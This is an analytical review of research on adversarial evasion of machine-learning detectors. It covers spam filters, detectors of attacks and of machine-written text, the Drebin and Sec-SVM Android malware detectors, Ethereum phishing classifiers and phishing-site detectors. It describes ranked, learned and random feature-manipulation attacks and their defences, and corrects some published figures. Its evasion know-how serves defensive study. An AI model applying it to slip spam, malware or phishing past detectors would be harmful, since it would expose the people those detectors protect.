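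Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, compared ways of scoring words on six neural spam filters. One method replaces each word in turn with an unknown token, which is much like deleting it. Another gives the filter each word alone and records how strongly the filter rates it as spam. On the Enron collection of emails, they deleted 3 per cent of the corpus, using each score in turn to choose what to delete. The accuracy of an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, fell from 98.6 to 96.7 per cent with the replacement score and to 65.4 per cent with the single-word score.

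Surprisingly, the score that ignores context did much more damage. The words it selected may occur in more messages, since an equal share of the corpus doesn't guarantee an equal number of edits per email. Hotoğlu and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen words, so their results show that the scoring methods differ but not how much either one improves on random selection.

### Turning the ranking against attack detectors

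Some systems add an attack detector, a second model that looks for signs that someone has altered a text to fool the classifier. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, used deletion ranking to make such detectors raise false alarms while leaving the classifier's answer correct. A human moderator who keeps seeing warnings about correctly classified texts may stop trusting the detector.

RedHerring targets the detector but ranks words by their effect on the classifier, because most attack detectors rely on the classifier's probabilities. It then uses BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, to suggest words to insert next to the top-ranked one. If a suggestion triggers the detector and leaves the classifier's label correct, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the suggestion that changes the detector's output most and moves on to the next position.

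Rusert tested three detectors. WDR removes each word and examines how the classifier's output changes. FGWS swaps rare words for common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance and checks whether the label changes. The table shows how many percentage points the detectors' accuracy fell on texts that originally contained no attack, averaged over three classifiers.

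| Texts | Average length in words | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 26.4 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 20.3 | 71.2 | 20.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 21 | 53.5 | 70.1 | 48.9 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 20 | 54.5 | 59.7 | 41.3 |

The classifiers became 3 to 8 points more accurate on average, because the attack rejects any word that would make them fail. Rusert concluded that short texts are more vulnerable, which makes sense if one new word is a twentieth of the text. That holds for WDR, but FGWS had its largest drop on the longest texts.

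In a small study, three people judged whether texts had been attacked. Their majority verdict matched the detector's on 87 per cent of unaltered texts but on only 41 per cent of RedHerring texts.

Rusert also retrained WDR on altered film reviews and, unlike Lowd and Meek, ran the attack again on the retrained model. WDR's accuracy under attack rose only from 3–11 per cent to 12–16 per cent. The systems are very different, but the result suggests that retraining works much less well when the attacker can search again. Ignoring an alarm when the classifier was more than about 90 per cent confident was simpler and worked better. On AG News, this raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9 to 82.6 per cent but lowered its accuracy on texts altered by an ordinary attack from 96.8 to 88.9 per cent.

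RedHerring doesn't show how much the ranking contributes, because Rusert didn't try inserting words at random positions. The attack also tests many candidate words at each position, and that search alone might be enough to trigger the detector at almost any position.

### A random control on machine-written text

In *Beyond Easy Wins*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) tested detectors for machine-written text against both random and selective word replacement. The random version replaced randomly selected words with a language model's top suggestion. The selective version replaced each of the words most typical of machine writing with the most human-sounding suggestion. Both versions replaced between 10 and 100 per cent of the words, leaving out very common ones such as "the".

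The table gives results for text from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model made by Meta. Each number is an area under the ROC curve, in per cent. This area is the chance that a detector scores a machine-written text higher than a human-written one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Before replacement | Random words | Chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 95.4 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 94.6 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
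| Log-Likelihood | 82.2 | 41.2 | 25.0 |
| Log-Rank | 82.5 | 44.2 | 26.4 |
| LRR | 81.5 | 58.5 | 36.1 |
| Rank | 76.3 | 50.1 | 46.5 |
| Radar | 79.8 | 88.1 | 82.3 |

Choosing which words to replace made a large difference for three detectors that rely on simple statistics about how predictable each word is. It made almost no difference for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, the strongest detectors on the original text. On text from another model, Mistral 7B, random replacement hurt Binoculars more than chosen replacement did. Radar, which its designers trained to withstand paraphrasing, performed better after both kinds of replacement.

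One likely reason is that Ayoobi and colleagues chose words by how strongly they indicate machine authorship across a whole collection of texts, without measuring each word's effect on the detector. According to *GradEscape* (2025), TextFooler, an attack that does query the detector to choose words and replacements, outperforms random synonym replacement at the same number of changed words.

The two versions also pick replacements differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which words to replace. At 100 per cent they replace the same words, so any remaining difference must come from the replacements. Ayoobi and colleagues found that chosen replacement reached its full effect at about 60 per cent of words and random replacement at about 80 per cent. Choosing the words therefore saved some edits, but both attacks had to replace most of the text to reach full effect.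 An attack that changes only a few words probably works only if the detector relies on a few words, as *MASH* (2026) also hypothesises.

### What a word count misses

Word choice can matter because a filter's weights are uneven, but an attacker has to consider more than the number of words changed. In Hotoğlu and colleagues' tests, deleting words chosen by the single-word score cut the LSTM's accuracy to 65.4 per cent, while replacing them with synonyms left it at 96.3 per cent. Many of the words had no synonym, so the replacement attack changed little. Any word can be deleted, but deletion can remove the sales pitch that the spammer wants people to read.

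In a companion work, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek give each feature its own penalty per unit of change, so the attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty rather than the fewest changes. Per-word penalties still don't account for how the words read together. *GradEscape* notes that word replacement can make a text much less fluent, and the BeamAttack study picks its final version by similarity in meaning to the original.

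Spammers can avoid some of this drawback by hiding the added words from the recipient. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) reports 23 real emails with hidden words inserted into high-risk phrases. The filter reads the extra words, but the recipient sees only the original phrase.

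## Android malware detectors: spreading the weight over more features

Of Lowd and Meek's two spam filters, the one that gave individual words more weight could be defeated with fewer well-chosen words. A designer could try to prevent this by limiting how much any single feature counts, so that the decision must depend on many features. Demontis, Melis and colleagues tried this on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017).

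### How Drebin scores an app

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed Drebin to run on the phone itself. They reported that it detected 94 per cent of the malware in a large dataset, with few false alarms.

Drebin examines an app without running it and extracts eight kinds of text string. Four kinds come from the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests. The other four come from the compiled code and include network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. Each string is a feature, set to 1 if the app contains it and 0 otherwise. Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, which contained more than a million such strings. They kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between the two groups, and accuracy hardly changed.

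The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It scores an app by adding up the weights of the features the app has, plus a constant, and flags the app if the score is 0 or more. Training penalises any malicious app that scores below +1 and any harmless app that scores above −1. It also penalises the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights but doesn't forbid them. In the trained SVM, the largest weight was about 2.5 on average, so one feature could move an app's score from +1 to −1.

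The feature that a fully informed attacker changed most often held 0.25 per cent of the SVM's total absolute weight. This is 25 times the 0.01 per cent it would hold if the weight were spread equally over 10,000 features.

As with the words in a spam filter, the L0 and L1 norms of a change both equal the number of changed features. But the attacker can't change every feature freely. Like the keywords in a PDF file, features are safer to add than to remove, and malware can't work without certain permissions.

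### Why a cap limits the attack

As the earlier arithmetic showed, an attacker with an L1 budget of ε can lower a linear score by at most ε times the largest weight. Written out for a change from x to x′, the fall in the score is

w·x − w·x′ = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Σ |wᵢ| |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ max|wᵢ| × Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε × max|wᵢ|

The first inequality comes from assuming that every change lowers the score. The second replaces each weight with the largest one, and the third uses the budget. Halving the largest weight therefore halves the limit.

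With binary features, ε is the number of changed features. If a malicious app scores 2.8 and the largest weight is 2.5, two changes may be enough to get it past the detector. If no weight is above 0.5, the attacker needs at least six changes.

Dividing every weight by five would not have the same effect, because the app's score would also fall to a fifth. Training prevents that drop by penalising malicious apps that score below +1. If no single weight is large enough to reach that score, the classifier has to combine more features.

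Sec-SVM is an ordinary SVM with an upper and a lower limit on each weight. Whenever a training step takes a weight past its limit, the algorithm moves it back. The candidates were upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower limits of -0.1, -0.5 and -1, and the chosen pair gave the best combination of ordinary accuracy and performance under simulated attack.

The cap on weights is meant for attackers who change few features. Demontis and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that the usual SVM penalty on squared weights amounts to training against worst-case noise with a limited L2 norm. Such noise tends to change every feature slightly. If the L1 norm is limited instead, the corresponding penalty is on the largest weight.

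### Two changes or fifteen

Demontis and colleagues trained the classifiers on 30,000 apps and repeated the experiment ten times with different random samples. The attacker knew every weight and changed the most useful features first. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless apps, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60 per cent after two changes, and Sec-SVM's after fifteen.

They describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although fifteen divided by two is 7.5. Even 7.5 is more than the fivefold drop in the largest weight, from 2.5 to 0.5. One reason may be that the limits they chose allowed larger weights for features typical of malware than for features typical of harmless apps. Adding harmless-looking features therefore achieved little, and the attack on Sec-SVM mostly involved trying to remove features instead, which is harder to do in a real app.

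Without an attack, the cap lowered Sec-SVM's detection rate only slightly, according to Demontis and colleagues, who plot the rates as curves. A version that used only the manifest, whose features an attacker can't easily remove, detected significantly less malware.

They also tested malware processed with DexGuard, a commercial tool for making legitimate apps hard to reverse-engineer. DexGuard changes much of an app's code without regard to the detector, yet the detection rate stayed at or above 90 per cent. This suggests that heavy editing by itself is a poor way to evade Drebin. The result isn't directly comparable with those for the two chosen changes, though, because the malware came from a different collection and DexGuard doesn't change many of the features Drebin uses.

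The cap can't stop an attacker who can change very many features. In one simulation, the attacker made malicious apps resemble harmless ones as closely as possible, and after enough changes the two groups had almost the same feature vectors, so no classifier could have used those features to tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues argue that so many changes would be hard to make without breaking the app or leaving traces, but they simulated the attacks on feature vectors and didn't measure how often a real app would still work afterward.

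### When the defender removes features

Designers often want a model to use fewer features, because smaller models run faster and are easier to understand. Demontis and colleagues conclude that using fewer features conflicts with security, since an attacker may need to change only a few of them to evade a sparse model.

If ten strings always appear together in one family of malware, a detector that gives each string a weight of 0.2 and has a threshold of 1 scores this malware at 2, and an attacker has to remove six strings to evade detection. Since any one string identifies the family just as well, a designer might drop nine of them and give the remaining one a weight of 2. Accuracy on existing malware stays the same, but the attacker has to remove only one string.

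In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) propose selecting features for both accuracy and resistance to evasion. Their method scores each candidate set by its accuracy plus a multiple of the average number of changes needed to evade a classifier trained on that set. It adds or removes one feature at a time, retraining and attacking the classifier at every step. This takes much more computation than ordinary selection, but the designer can do it before deploying the detector.

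They tested the method on spam and malicious PDF files rather than Android apps. For spam, they selected between 100 and 400 words from a list of 500 and let the attacker change up to 20 words per message. At every set size they reported, their method caught significantly more of the altered spam than ordinary feature selection did, with no significant loss on unaltered mail. However, 20 changes could still get a spam message past the filter almost every time, even when the attacker had to practise on a substitute filter.

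The PDF results were less certain. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any. When the attacker knew the classifier fully, few of the differences between the two selection methods were statistically significant. When the attacker had only a substitute classifier, the new method did significantly better with 23, 46 or 68 features, once more than three keywords had been added. The new method mainly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files, which were no use to an attacker who could only add keywords, so the choice of features mattered as well as their number.

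Zhang and colleagues also trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between how even a classifier's weights were and how many changes it took to evade it. They suggest that evenness is a poor measure of security because it doesn't take the data into account. The inequality above supports this explanation, since the number of changes an attacker needs depends on the malware's score as well as on the largest weight. A classifier with very even weights is still easy to evade if most malware scores only just above the threshold. Sec-SVM's training partly avoids this problem by pushing scores away from the threshold while limiting the weights.

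*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018), by contrast, proposes feature selection as a defence. It compares models with different numbers of features using a normalised measure of the smallest change that causes an error. The choice of measure could affect the conclusion. If evading a 50-feature model takes 5 changes and evading a 500-feature model takes 20, the larger model is harder to evade by count. It is easier to evade by proportion, because the attacker changes only 4 per cent of its features, compared with 10 per cent of the smaller model's. The count is probably the better measure of difficulty for an attacker who has to make each change by hand.

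### Features that can replace one another

Counting changed features can also mislead when an attacker has several ways to achieve the same thing. If a filter treats "money" as a sign of spam, a spammer can write "cash" instead. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) calls this cross-substitution. It groups interchangeable features and gives the attacker a smaller penalty for replacing one with another from the same group.

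Their main experiment used the Enron emails and four kinds of classifier. They ranked words by how much their frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail, trained each classifier on between 5 and 1,000 of the top words, and then simulated a spammer who could query it. The error was typically lowest with a moderate number of words when there was no spammer, but tended to be lowest with a larger number when there was one. Letting the spammer replace words with versions that had up to two changed letters could increase the error further.

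More features therefore helped, even at some risk of overfitting (learning accidents of the training data). Li and Vorobeychik also propose two defences besides adding features. The simpler one merges each group into a single feature that records whether any member is present, so replacing "money" with "cash" doesn't change the feature's value. They report that this made the classifiers significantly more resistant. The other combines a penalty that favours sparse models with a simulation of how attackers would respond to each choice of weights. They report that it significantly outperformed the existing alternatives, so a fairly sparse model may resist attacks if its designer accounts for them during training.

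Drebin's features are also connected. For example, some restricted system calls require a permission, and Drebin records calls and permissions as separate features. A single edit to an app may therefore change several features at once. The attacker's effort depends on the number of edits, but the cap limits only the effect of each feature. With a cap of 0.5, an edit that changes four features could still lower the score by 2.

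### Attacks that adapt to the cap

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested Sec-SVM and six other detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. In the setting most favourable to attackers, they train a substitute of the same type as the target on separate data, so the substitute for Sec-SVM also has capped weights. They can then submit each malicious app to the target up to 20 times, learning only whether it is flagged.

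All the attacks used the same set of changes, which only add features found in harmless apps and are meant to leave the malicious app working. McFadden and colleagues calculated the results from each change's already known effect on the features. The table shows the percentage of apps that evaded detection, averaged over three sets of features. The ranked attack picks the changes that most lower the substitute's score. The learned attack, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to decide which changes to make and when to submit the app.

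| Detector | Random changes | Ranked changes | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 74.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Sec-SVM | 54.3 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| Random forest | 70.7 | 65.8 | 93.3 |
| DeepDrebin | 57.9 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| RAMDA | 82.6 | 64.5 | 99.9 |
| HCC | 81.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 |
| DRMD | 16.8 | 25.2 | 90.2 |

The cap reduced the success rate of random changes by about 20 percentage points but gave almost no protection against ranked ones. This is consistent with the earlier result, where evasion took fifteen changes instead of two, because the 2026 experiment limits submissions and an attacker can make several changes before each one. If changes are easy to make, needing more of them won't stop the attacker.

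Random changes did surprisingly well here, whereas random dictionary words had made email look more like spam. This is probably partly because the changes come from harmless apps, so many of them push the score toward harmless. The attacker also gets 20 attempts.

Ranking added 25 percentage points to the success rate against the standard SVM and 44 against Sec-SVM. Ranked changes did worse than random ones against the random forest, which combines many decision trees, and RAMDA, a neural detector, probably because the substitute's scores were a poor guide to those targets. McFadden and colleagues also tried every combination of substitute and target, including pairs that differed in type and features. Across all combinations, ranking raised the success rate only from 59.4 to 65.2 per cent, while the learned attack reached 78.8 per cent.

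These tests also measured how much the cap worsens detection when no one is trying to evade the detector. In the first month after training, the standard SVM had an F1 score of 81.7 and Sec-SVM scored 78.7. F1 averages the percentage of flagged apps that are malicious and the percentage of malicious apps that are flagged, and it falls sharply if either is low.

### Adding attacked apps to the training data

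McFadden and colleagues then retrained the detectors over 15 rounds, each time adding malicious apps that had evaded the previous version. They trained one set of detectors on examples from the ranked attack and another on examples from the learned attack. The table gives the results for the two SVMs with Drebin's features. The attackers now had full access to the detector and could query it without limit.

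| Detector | Source of training examples | F1 without attack, first month | Ranked attack succeeds | Learned attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | Ranked attack | 80.7 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Sec-SVM | Ranked attack | 68.3 | 49.3% | 48.4% |
| Standard SVM | Learned attack | 73.7 | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Sec-SVM | Learned attack | 60.8 | 9.3% | 8.9% |

After retraining on examples from the ranked attack, the standard SVM remained completely open to attack, while Sec-SVM, which caps the weights, stopped about half the attempts. Retraining may have lowered the weights that the ranked attack had used but left others large, which the cap would prevent.

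The learned attack produced more varied examples, and after training on them, both detectors stopped about 90 per cent of attacks. The cap added less than one percentage point to that rate and left Sec-SVM with a much lower F1 score in the first month. Over three years of newer apps, though, the retrained Sec-SVM had an average F1 score of 32.2, compared with 25.0 for the retrained standard SVM, so the capped detector performed better as apps changed.

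Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker could use changes that the defender had not trained against. McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors using only half of the available changes. The learned attack then succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time, averaged over all seven detectors, when limited to the same half, and 91.3 per cent of the time when it could use the full collection. Lowd and Meek did not test their retrained spam filters this way.

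Regular retraining may help a defender keep up. When McFadden and colleagues updated the detectors every month with new apps and versions of those apps modified to evade detection, an attacker with full access had an average success rate of 0.6 per cent over three years. However, the attacker did not update the strategy it had learned at the start.

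## Ethereum fraud detectors: chosen fields against changes to every field

In the spam and Android experiments, each feature was either present or absent, so an attacker couldn't change it slightly. A payment record also contains numbers, such as an amount and a time, which can change by a little or a lot. In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations*, Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of fraudulent payments on Ethereum, a public ledger that records transfers of a currency called ether and runs programs called smart contracts.

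The random forest detected 30 per cent of phishing transactions after edits to three chosen fields and 33 per cent after random changes to every field. The difference appears much larger in the reported figures, where the chosen edits cut phishing detection from 96 to 1 per cent and the random changes left accuracy at about 96 per cent. But the 1 per cent is almost certainly a calculation error, and the accuracy figure covers all transactions, most of them harmless.

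### The transactions and the detectors

The first dataset, from Kabla and colleagues, has 23,472 transactions: 15,989 harmless and 7,483 phishing. Each record includes the time, the sender's and receiver's addresses, the amount, and the block height, which is the transaction's position in the ledger.

The second dataset, from Al-Emari and colleagues, has 71,250 transactions: 57,000 harmless, 11,143 scams, 3,106 phishing and one fake coin offering. It also records gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work. The sender sets a limit on the gas a transaction may use and a price for each unit.

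Alghuried and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on 80 per cent of each dataset. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is above 0.5 ether. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. A nearest-neighbour detector finds the most similar transactions in the training data and copies their label.

Accuracy can be misleading with these datasets. A detector that labelled every transaction harmless would be right 68 per cent of the time on the first and 80 per cent on the second, without catching any fraud.

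### Changing one field

On the first dataset, Alghuried and colleagues changed one field at a time in both harmless and phishing transactions. They moved the timestamp later, changed the amount, or replaced an address with another from the dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Change | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Five minutes later | 98 | 97 | 93 |
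| One hour later | 97 | 96 | 90 |
| One day later | 95 | 94 | 83 |
| Uniform change to the amount | 69 | 69 | 96 |
| Proportional change to the amount | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Different sender | 87 | 92 | 85 |
| Different receiver | 84 | 93 | 93 |

The nearest-neighbour detector had an accuracy of 96 per cent before the attacks on amounts, and neither change to the amount affected it. These tests seem to include the training transactions, because the reported counts add up to the whole dataset. The accuracy before the attacks is therefore probably higher than it would be on new transactions.

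"Uniform" here means making the same change to the amount in every transaction. The other fields do not change, so the perturbation is still selective. It made the forest almost useless, with only 119 of the 23,472 transactions labelled as phishing. The proportional change, which varied each amount by a random percentage, had almost no effect.

Thresholds can explain the difference. Suppose a decision tree classifies transactions of less than 0.001 ether as phishing. Many Ethereum transactions transfer no ether because they only call a smart contract. Adding 0.01 ether to each would move them all above the threshold, but a percentage change would leave them at zero. The damage to the tree's accuracy depends on how many transactions cross a threshold, so even a very small change can cause errors.

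Alghuried and colleagues describe the uniform change as adding a fixed percentage, and give the size of both the uniform and selective changes as 1 per cent. But multiplying every amount by 1.01 shouldn't harm the detector much more than random changes of a similar size. The results make more sense if the uniform change added the same sum to every amount.

A nearest-neighbour detector compares transactions by distance instead of using thresholds, and fields with large numbers dominate that distance. The timestamps are in seconds, so a one-day delay adds 86,400. If the amounts are much smaller numbers, changing them hardly affects which transactions are nearest. This would explain why the detector lost 11 points to the delay and none to the changed amounts.

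It also shows why a norm calculated on raw fields would be a poor budget here. The norm would be enormous for the one-day delay and close to zero for a small change in the amount of ether, although changing the amount did much more damage to the forest and the tree.

The delayed records also couldn't exist on the real ledger. In *Phishing in Wonderland*, Alghuried and Mohaisen (2026) found a correlation of 0.99 between timestamp and block height in data from the same source. A fraudster who waits a day changes both fields, so editing the timestamp alone doesn't show what waiting would achieve.

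### Three fields or all of them

Alghuried and colleagues used the second dataset to compare three kinds of attack:

- Fixed rules changed a few fields, depending on the type of transaction. In phishing transactions, they replaced both addresses with random strings that the detector had never seen and altered the amount. In scams, they altered the gas limit and gas price. In harmless transactions, they slightly altered the amount and the time.
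- The fast gradient sign method changed the amount, gas limit, gas price and time.
- Random perturbations changed every field.

They call the first two attacks "targeted" and the random changes "untargeted", which mixes the two meanings of "targeted". The class they refer to is also the transaction's own class, not a wrong one.

They report that the fixed rules cut the forest's phishing detection from 96 to 1 per cent and its scam detection from 99 to 14 per cent, but their own counts contradict both results. After the attack, the forest labelled 325 of the test set's 629 phishing transactions as harmless and 117 as scams, which leaves 187 correct, or 30 per cent.

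The reported 1 per cent appears to come from dividing 187 by all 14,250 test transactions. *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Alghuried and Mohaisen, gives the figure as 1.31 per cent, which matches this calculation. All nine reported results, for three detectors and three classes, match in the same way. The table shows detection rates in per cent, with the last column recalculated from the number of transactions that changed label.

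| Detector and class | Before attack | After attack, as reported | After attack, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, phishing | 96 | 1 | 30 |
| Random forest, scams | 99 | 14 | 87 |
| Decision tree, phishing | 97 | 1 | 25 |
| Decision tree, scams | 99 | 14 | 85 |
| Nearest neighbours, phishing | 41 | 2 | 37 |
| Nearest neighbours, scams | 67 | 8 | 44 |

The attack on phishing transactions still seriously weakened the random forest and the decision tree, but most scams remained detectable. The random forest mislabelled only 5 of 11,431 harmless transactions, so its accuracy on them barely changed, although it was reported as falling from 100 to 84 per cent.

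Random changes to every field cut the forest's phishing detection from 96 to 33 per cent and the tree's from 97 to 15 per cent. The forest's overall accuracy was still 95.8 per cent, because phishing makes up only about 4 per cent of the test set.

The three-field attack was therefore only slightly more effective than random changes against the forest, and less effective against the tree. Against the nearest-neighbour detector, the fixed rules lowered phishing detection by about 5 points, while random changes did not affect overall accuracy.

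Editing the chosen fields, gas limit and price, may have been slightly more effective than random changes at getting scams past the forest. The forest missed nearly 13 per cent of scams after those edits, while its overall accuracy under random changes implies that it missed at most about 8 per cent.

### Gradient signs without gradients

The gradient-sign attack cut the forest's phishing detection to 48 per cent and did less damage than random changes to every field. It should have had an advantage, since it is the only one of the three attacks meant to calculate a direction for each change.

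However, the tree and the forest have no useful gradient, because their output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The same is true of an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector. An attacker could train a neural network on the same data and use its gradients, but Alghuried and colleagues don't say where their gradients came from or how large the changes were. Attacks designed for trees exist and would be a better test.

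The method also had very different effects on the other two detectors. After the attack on phishing transactions, the nearest-neighbour detector found no phishing, while the tree's overall accuracy fell to about 10 per cent. Because 80 per cent of the transactions were harmless, the tree must have mislabelled most of the harmless ones. In the test aimed at harmless transactions, it recognised only 2 per cent of them. Such errors would be disastrous for a detector in use, but a fraudster wants the opposite error, in which phishing is labelled harmless.

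The 2025 paper gives the tree's phishing detection rate as 0.75, but *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* gives it as 0.75 per cent, so it is unclear how much phishing the tree missed. The higher figure, 75 per cent, fits the reported overall accuracy better. If the tree recognised 2 per cent of harmless transactions, 75 per cent of phishing and 30 per cent of scams (the rates reported in three separate tests), its overall accuracy would be 9.5 per cent, at the low end of the reported range of 9.5 to 10.2 per cent.

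### Which fields mattered

Alghuried and colleagues also applied random changes to smaller groups of fields. They call these attacks untargeted too, although each changes only certain fields. The table shows the forest's phishing detection rate in per cent.

| Fields changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both addresses | 74 | 0 |
| Timestamp | 91 | 0 |
| Block number | 91 | 19 |
| Timestamp and block number | 91 | 0 |
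| Amount | 56 | 27 |
| Gas limit | 56 | 45 |
| Gas price | 56 | 48 |
| Amount, gas limit and gas price | 56 | 19 |

The starting rates differ between groups, and all are below the 96 per cent in the main experiment. The detectors in these tests were probably trained on different sets of fields. This could explain why changing two addresses stopped all phishing detection, while changing every field, including the addresses, left it at 33 per cent. A detector that uses only a few fields has little other information when one of them becomes unreliable.

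Within a group, the starting rate is the same, so these tests are closer to a fair comparison. Changing the amount alone lowered the forest's detection rate by 29 points, and changing all three financial fields lowered it by 37. For the tree, the drops were 28 and 30 points. Changing only the gas limit or gas price had much less effect. The choice of field therefore mattered a great deal, but changing more fields still helped the attacker, who did not have to divide a fixed perturbation budget among them.

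A simpler explanation for the address results may be that, when the same phisher appears in many training transactions, a detector can learn that phisher's address instead of any general sign of fraud. Replacing the address with a new random string then removes what the detector had memorised. The size of this change is hard to judge because addresses, like names, have no meaningful numerical distance between them.

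The data from Kabla and colleagues would make such memorisation easy. Alghuried and Mohaisen examined a version in which phishing records had been duplicated to balance the classes, and found 3,464 repeated sender addresses across 83,209 rows, an average of 24 rows each. When the same address appears in both the training and test data, a detector can score well without learning to recognise new phishers.

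However, the tree can't have relied only on memorised senders. When Alghuried and Mohaisen gave every transaction a new sender address in the 2026 tests, the tree's phishing detection fell only from 100 to 91 per cent. It also used time, block height and the transaction's input data. Another tree that used only time and block height detected almost all the phishing, probably because the phishing transactions in this dataset cluster in certain periods. Those periods may be no more useful than old addresses for detecting future fraud.

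### What a matched test would need

The fixed rules and the random changes differed in much more than the number of fields. The rules edited phishing, scams and harmless transactions differently, and the edits had no common size limit. Alghuried and colleagues chose the fields by judgment, without first measuring each one's effect on the detector. The replacement addresses were also random, so the phishing attack only partly tested directed changes.

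A fairer comparison would use one trained detector throughout and test it on transactions whose addresses don't appear in its training data. The researchers could divide each numerical field by its usual spread, so that a limit on the total change means roughly the same thing in every field. They would need to count address replacements separately.

Researchers could then compare changing the chosen fields with changing every field and with changing many random sets of the same number of fields, all under the same limits on changes and queries. For each field it changes, every attack could try both an increase and a decrease and keep whichever lowers the detector's fraud score. For a small tree or forest, researchers could also use an exact search to find the smallest edit that evades detection.

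The researchers should also report separate detection rates for phishing and scams. Overall accuracy can hide most of the damage, as it did for the random forest, or make false alarms look like successful attacks, as it did for the decision tree.

Changes with the same budget in feature space may still take a fraudster different amounts of effort. A phisher who receives money from victims can set up a new receiving address, but can't choose the victims' addresses and has limited control over what they pay. A phisher who moves stolen money between accounts controls more of the transaction record. A realistic budget would have to reflect who sends the transaction.

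### Retraining and safer fields

In the 2025 study, Alghuried and colleagues added altered transactions to the training data and tested the detectors again. On the first dataset, the random forest and decision tree regained their original accuracy on transactions with altered times or amounts. On the second, they report 99 per cent accuracy for both and 98 per cent for the nearest-neighbour detector, which still labelled 8 to 10 per cent of phishing transactions as harmless.

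But they tested the retrained detectors on the same kinds of changes they had used for training. In McFadden and colleagues' Android experiments, this kind of protection mostly disappeared when the attacker could use changes that the defender hadn't trained against. The timestamp tests again cover the whole first dataset, so the retraining data may have included altered copies of the transactions the detector had to classify.

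Alghuried and colleagues also recommend relying on timestamps and addresses, which they consider more resistant to manipulation than amounts. The first dataset gives this some support, because changing either did less damage to the forest and the tree than the uniform change to the amount. The second dataset contradicts it, because random changes to the timestamp, or to both addresses, left all three detectors finding essentially no phishing.

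In their 2026 paper, Alghuried and Mohaisen classify time as easy to manipulate, since a sender can choose when to submit a transaction or change the fee to affect how quickly it goes through. They consider the block number resilient because nobody can realistically alter it once the ledger has recorded the transaction. But a fraudster can get a later block number by sending the transaction later, so the same delay can also affect a detector that relies on block numbers.

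## Phishing-site detectors: the cheapest edits

A phishing site imitates a bank or another trusted business to collect passwords and card details. The phisher builds the site himself, so he controls more of the detector's inputs than a fraudster on Ethereum does. But some changes take him much longer than others. He can rewrite a page in an afternoon, but he has to wait years for a new domain to age. Researchers first asked which features matter most to these detectors, and later which changes that help a site evade detection take the least effort.

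### Moving the most important features

Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, described an attack that uses no gradients and works on any type of model. The attacker needs to know which features the detector reads and their average values in phishing and legitimate pages. The attack, called FIGA, has four steps:

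1. Rank the features by importance, using any standard method.
2. Compare each feature's average in phishing pages with its average in legitimate ones, to find the direction that makes a page look more legitimate.
3. Rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, add up the page's values and multiply the sum by a chosen number, ε. The result is the total change.
4. Divide this total equally among the top n features, and move each one in its useful direction until it has used its share or reached 0 or 1.

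If a page's rescaled values add up to 10, an ε of 0.2 gives a total change of 2. The attacker could move two features by 1 each, or 20 features by 0.1 each. This is an L1 budget, so varying the number of features changed, n, while keeping ε fixed would test whether concentrating the change in fewer features helps the attacker.

Gressel and colleagues didn't report that comparison. They tried 13,000 settings, combining every n from 1 to 52 with 50 values of ε and five ranking methods, and reported the best result against each detector. The table shows these results and those of a later test on real pages. The success rate is the fall in the detection rate as a percentage of the original rate.

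| Detector | Success on feature values | Features changed | ε | Success on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 6 | 0.25 | 1.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 100% | 7 | 0.57 | 12.7% |
| FastAI tabular network | 100% | 49 | 0.49 | 21.1% |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 25 | 4.0 | 24.0% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 21 | 4.0 | 10.7% |
| XGBoost (a combination of trees) | 99.5% | 20 | 4.0 | 8.5% |

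The attack could also defeat logistic regression and the two neural networks completely by changing one feature, if ε was large enough. Defeating the tree-based detectors required an ε of 4, which allows a total change four times the sum of the page's original values. A perturbation that large is not small in any practical sense, because the attack can push many features to the end of their range.

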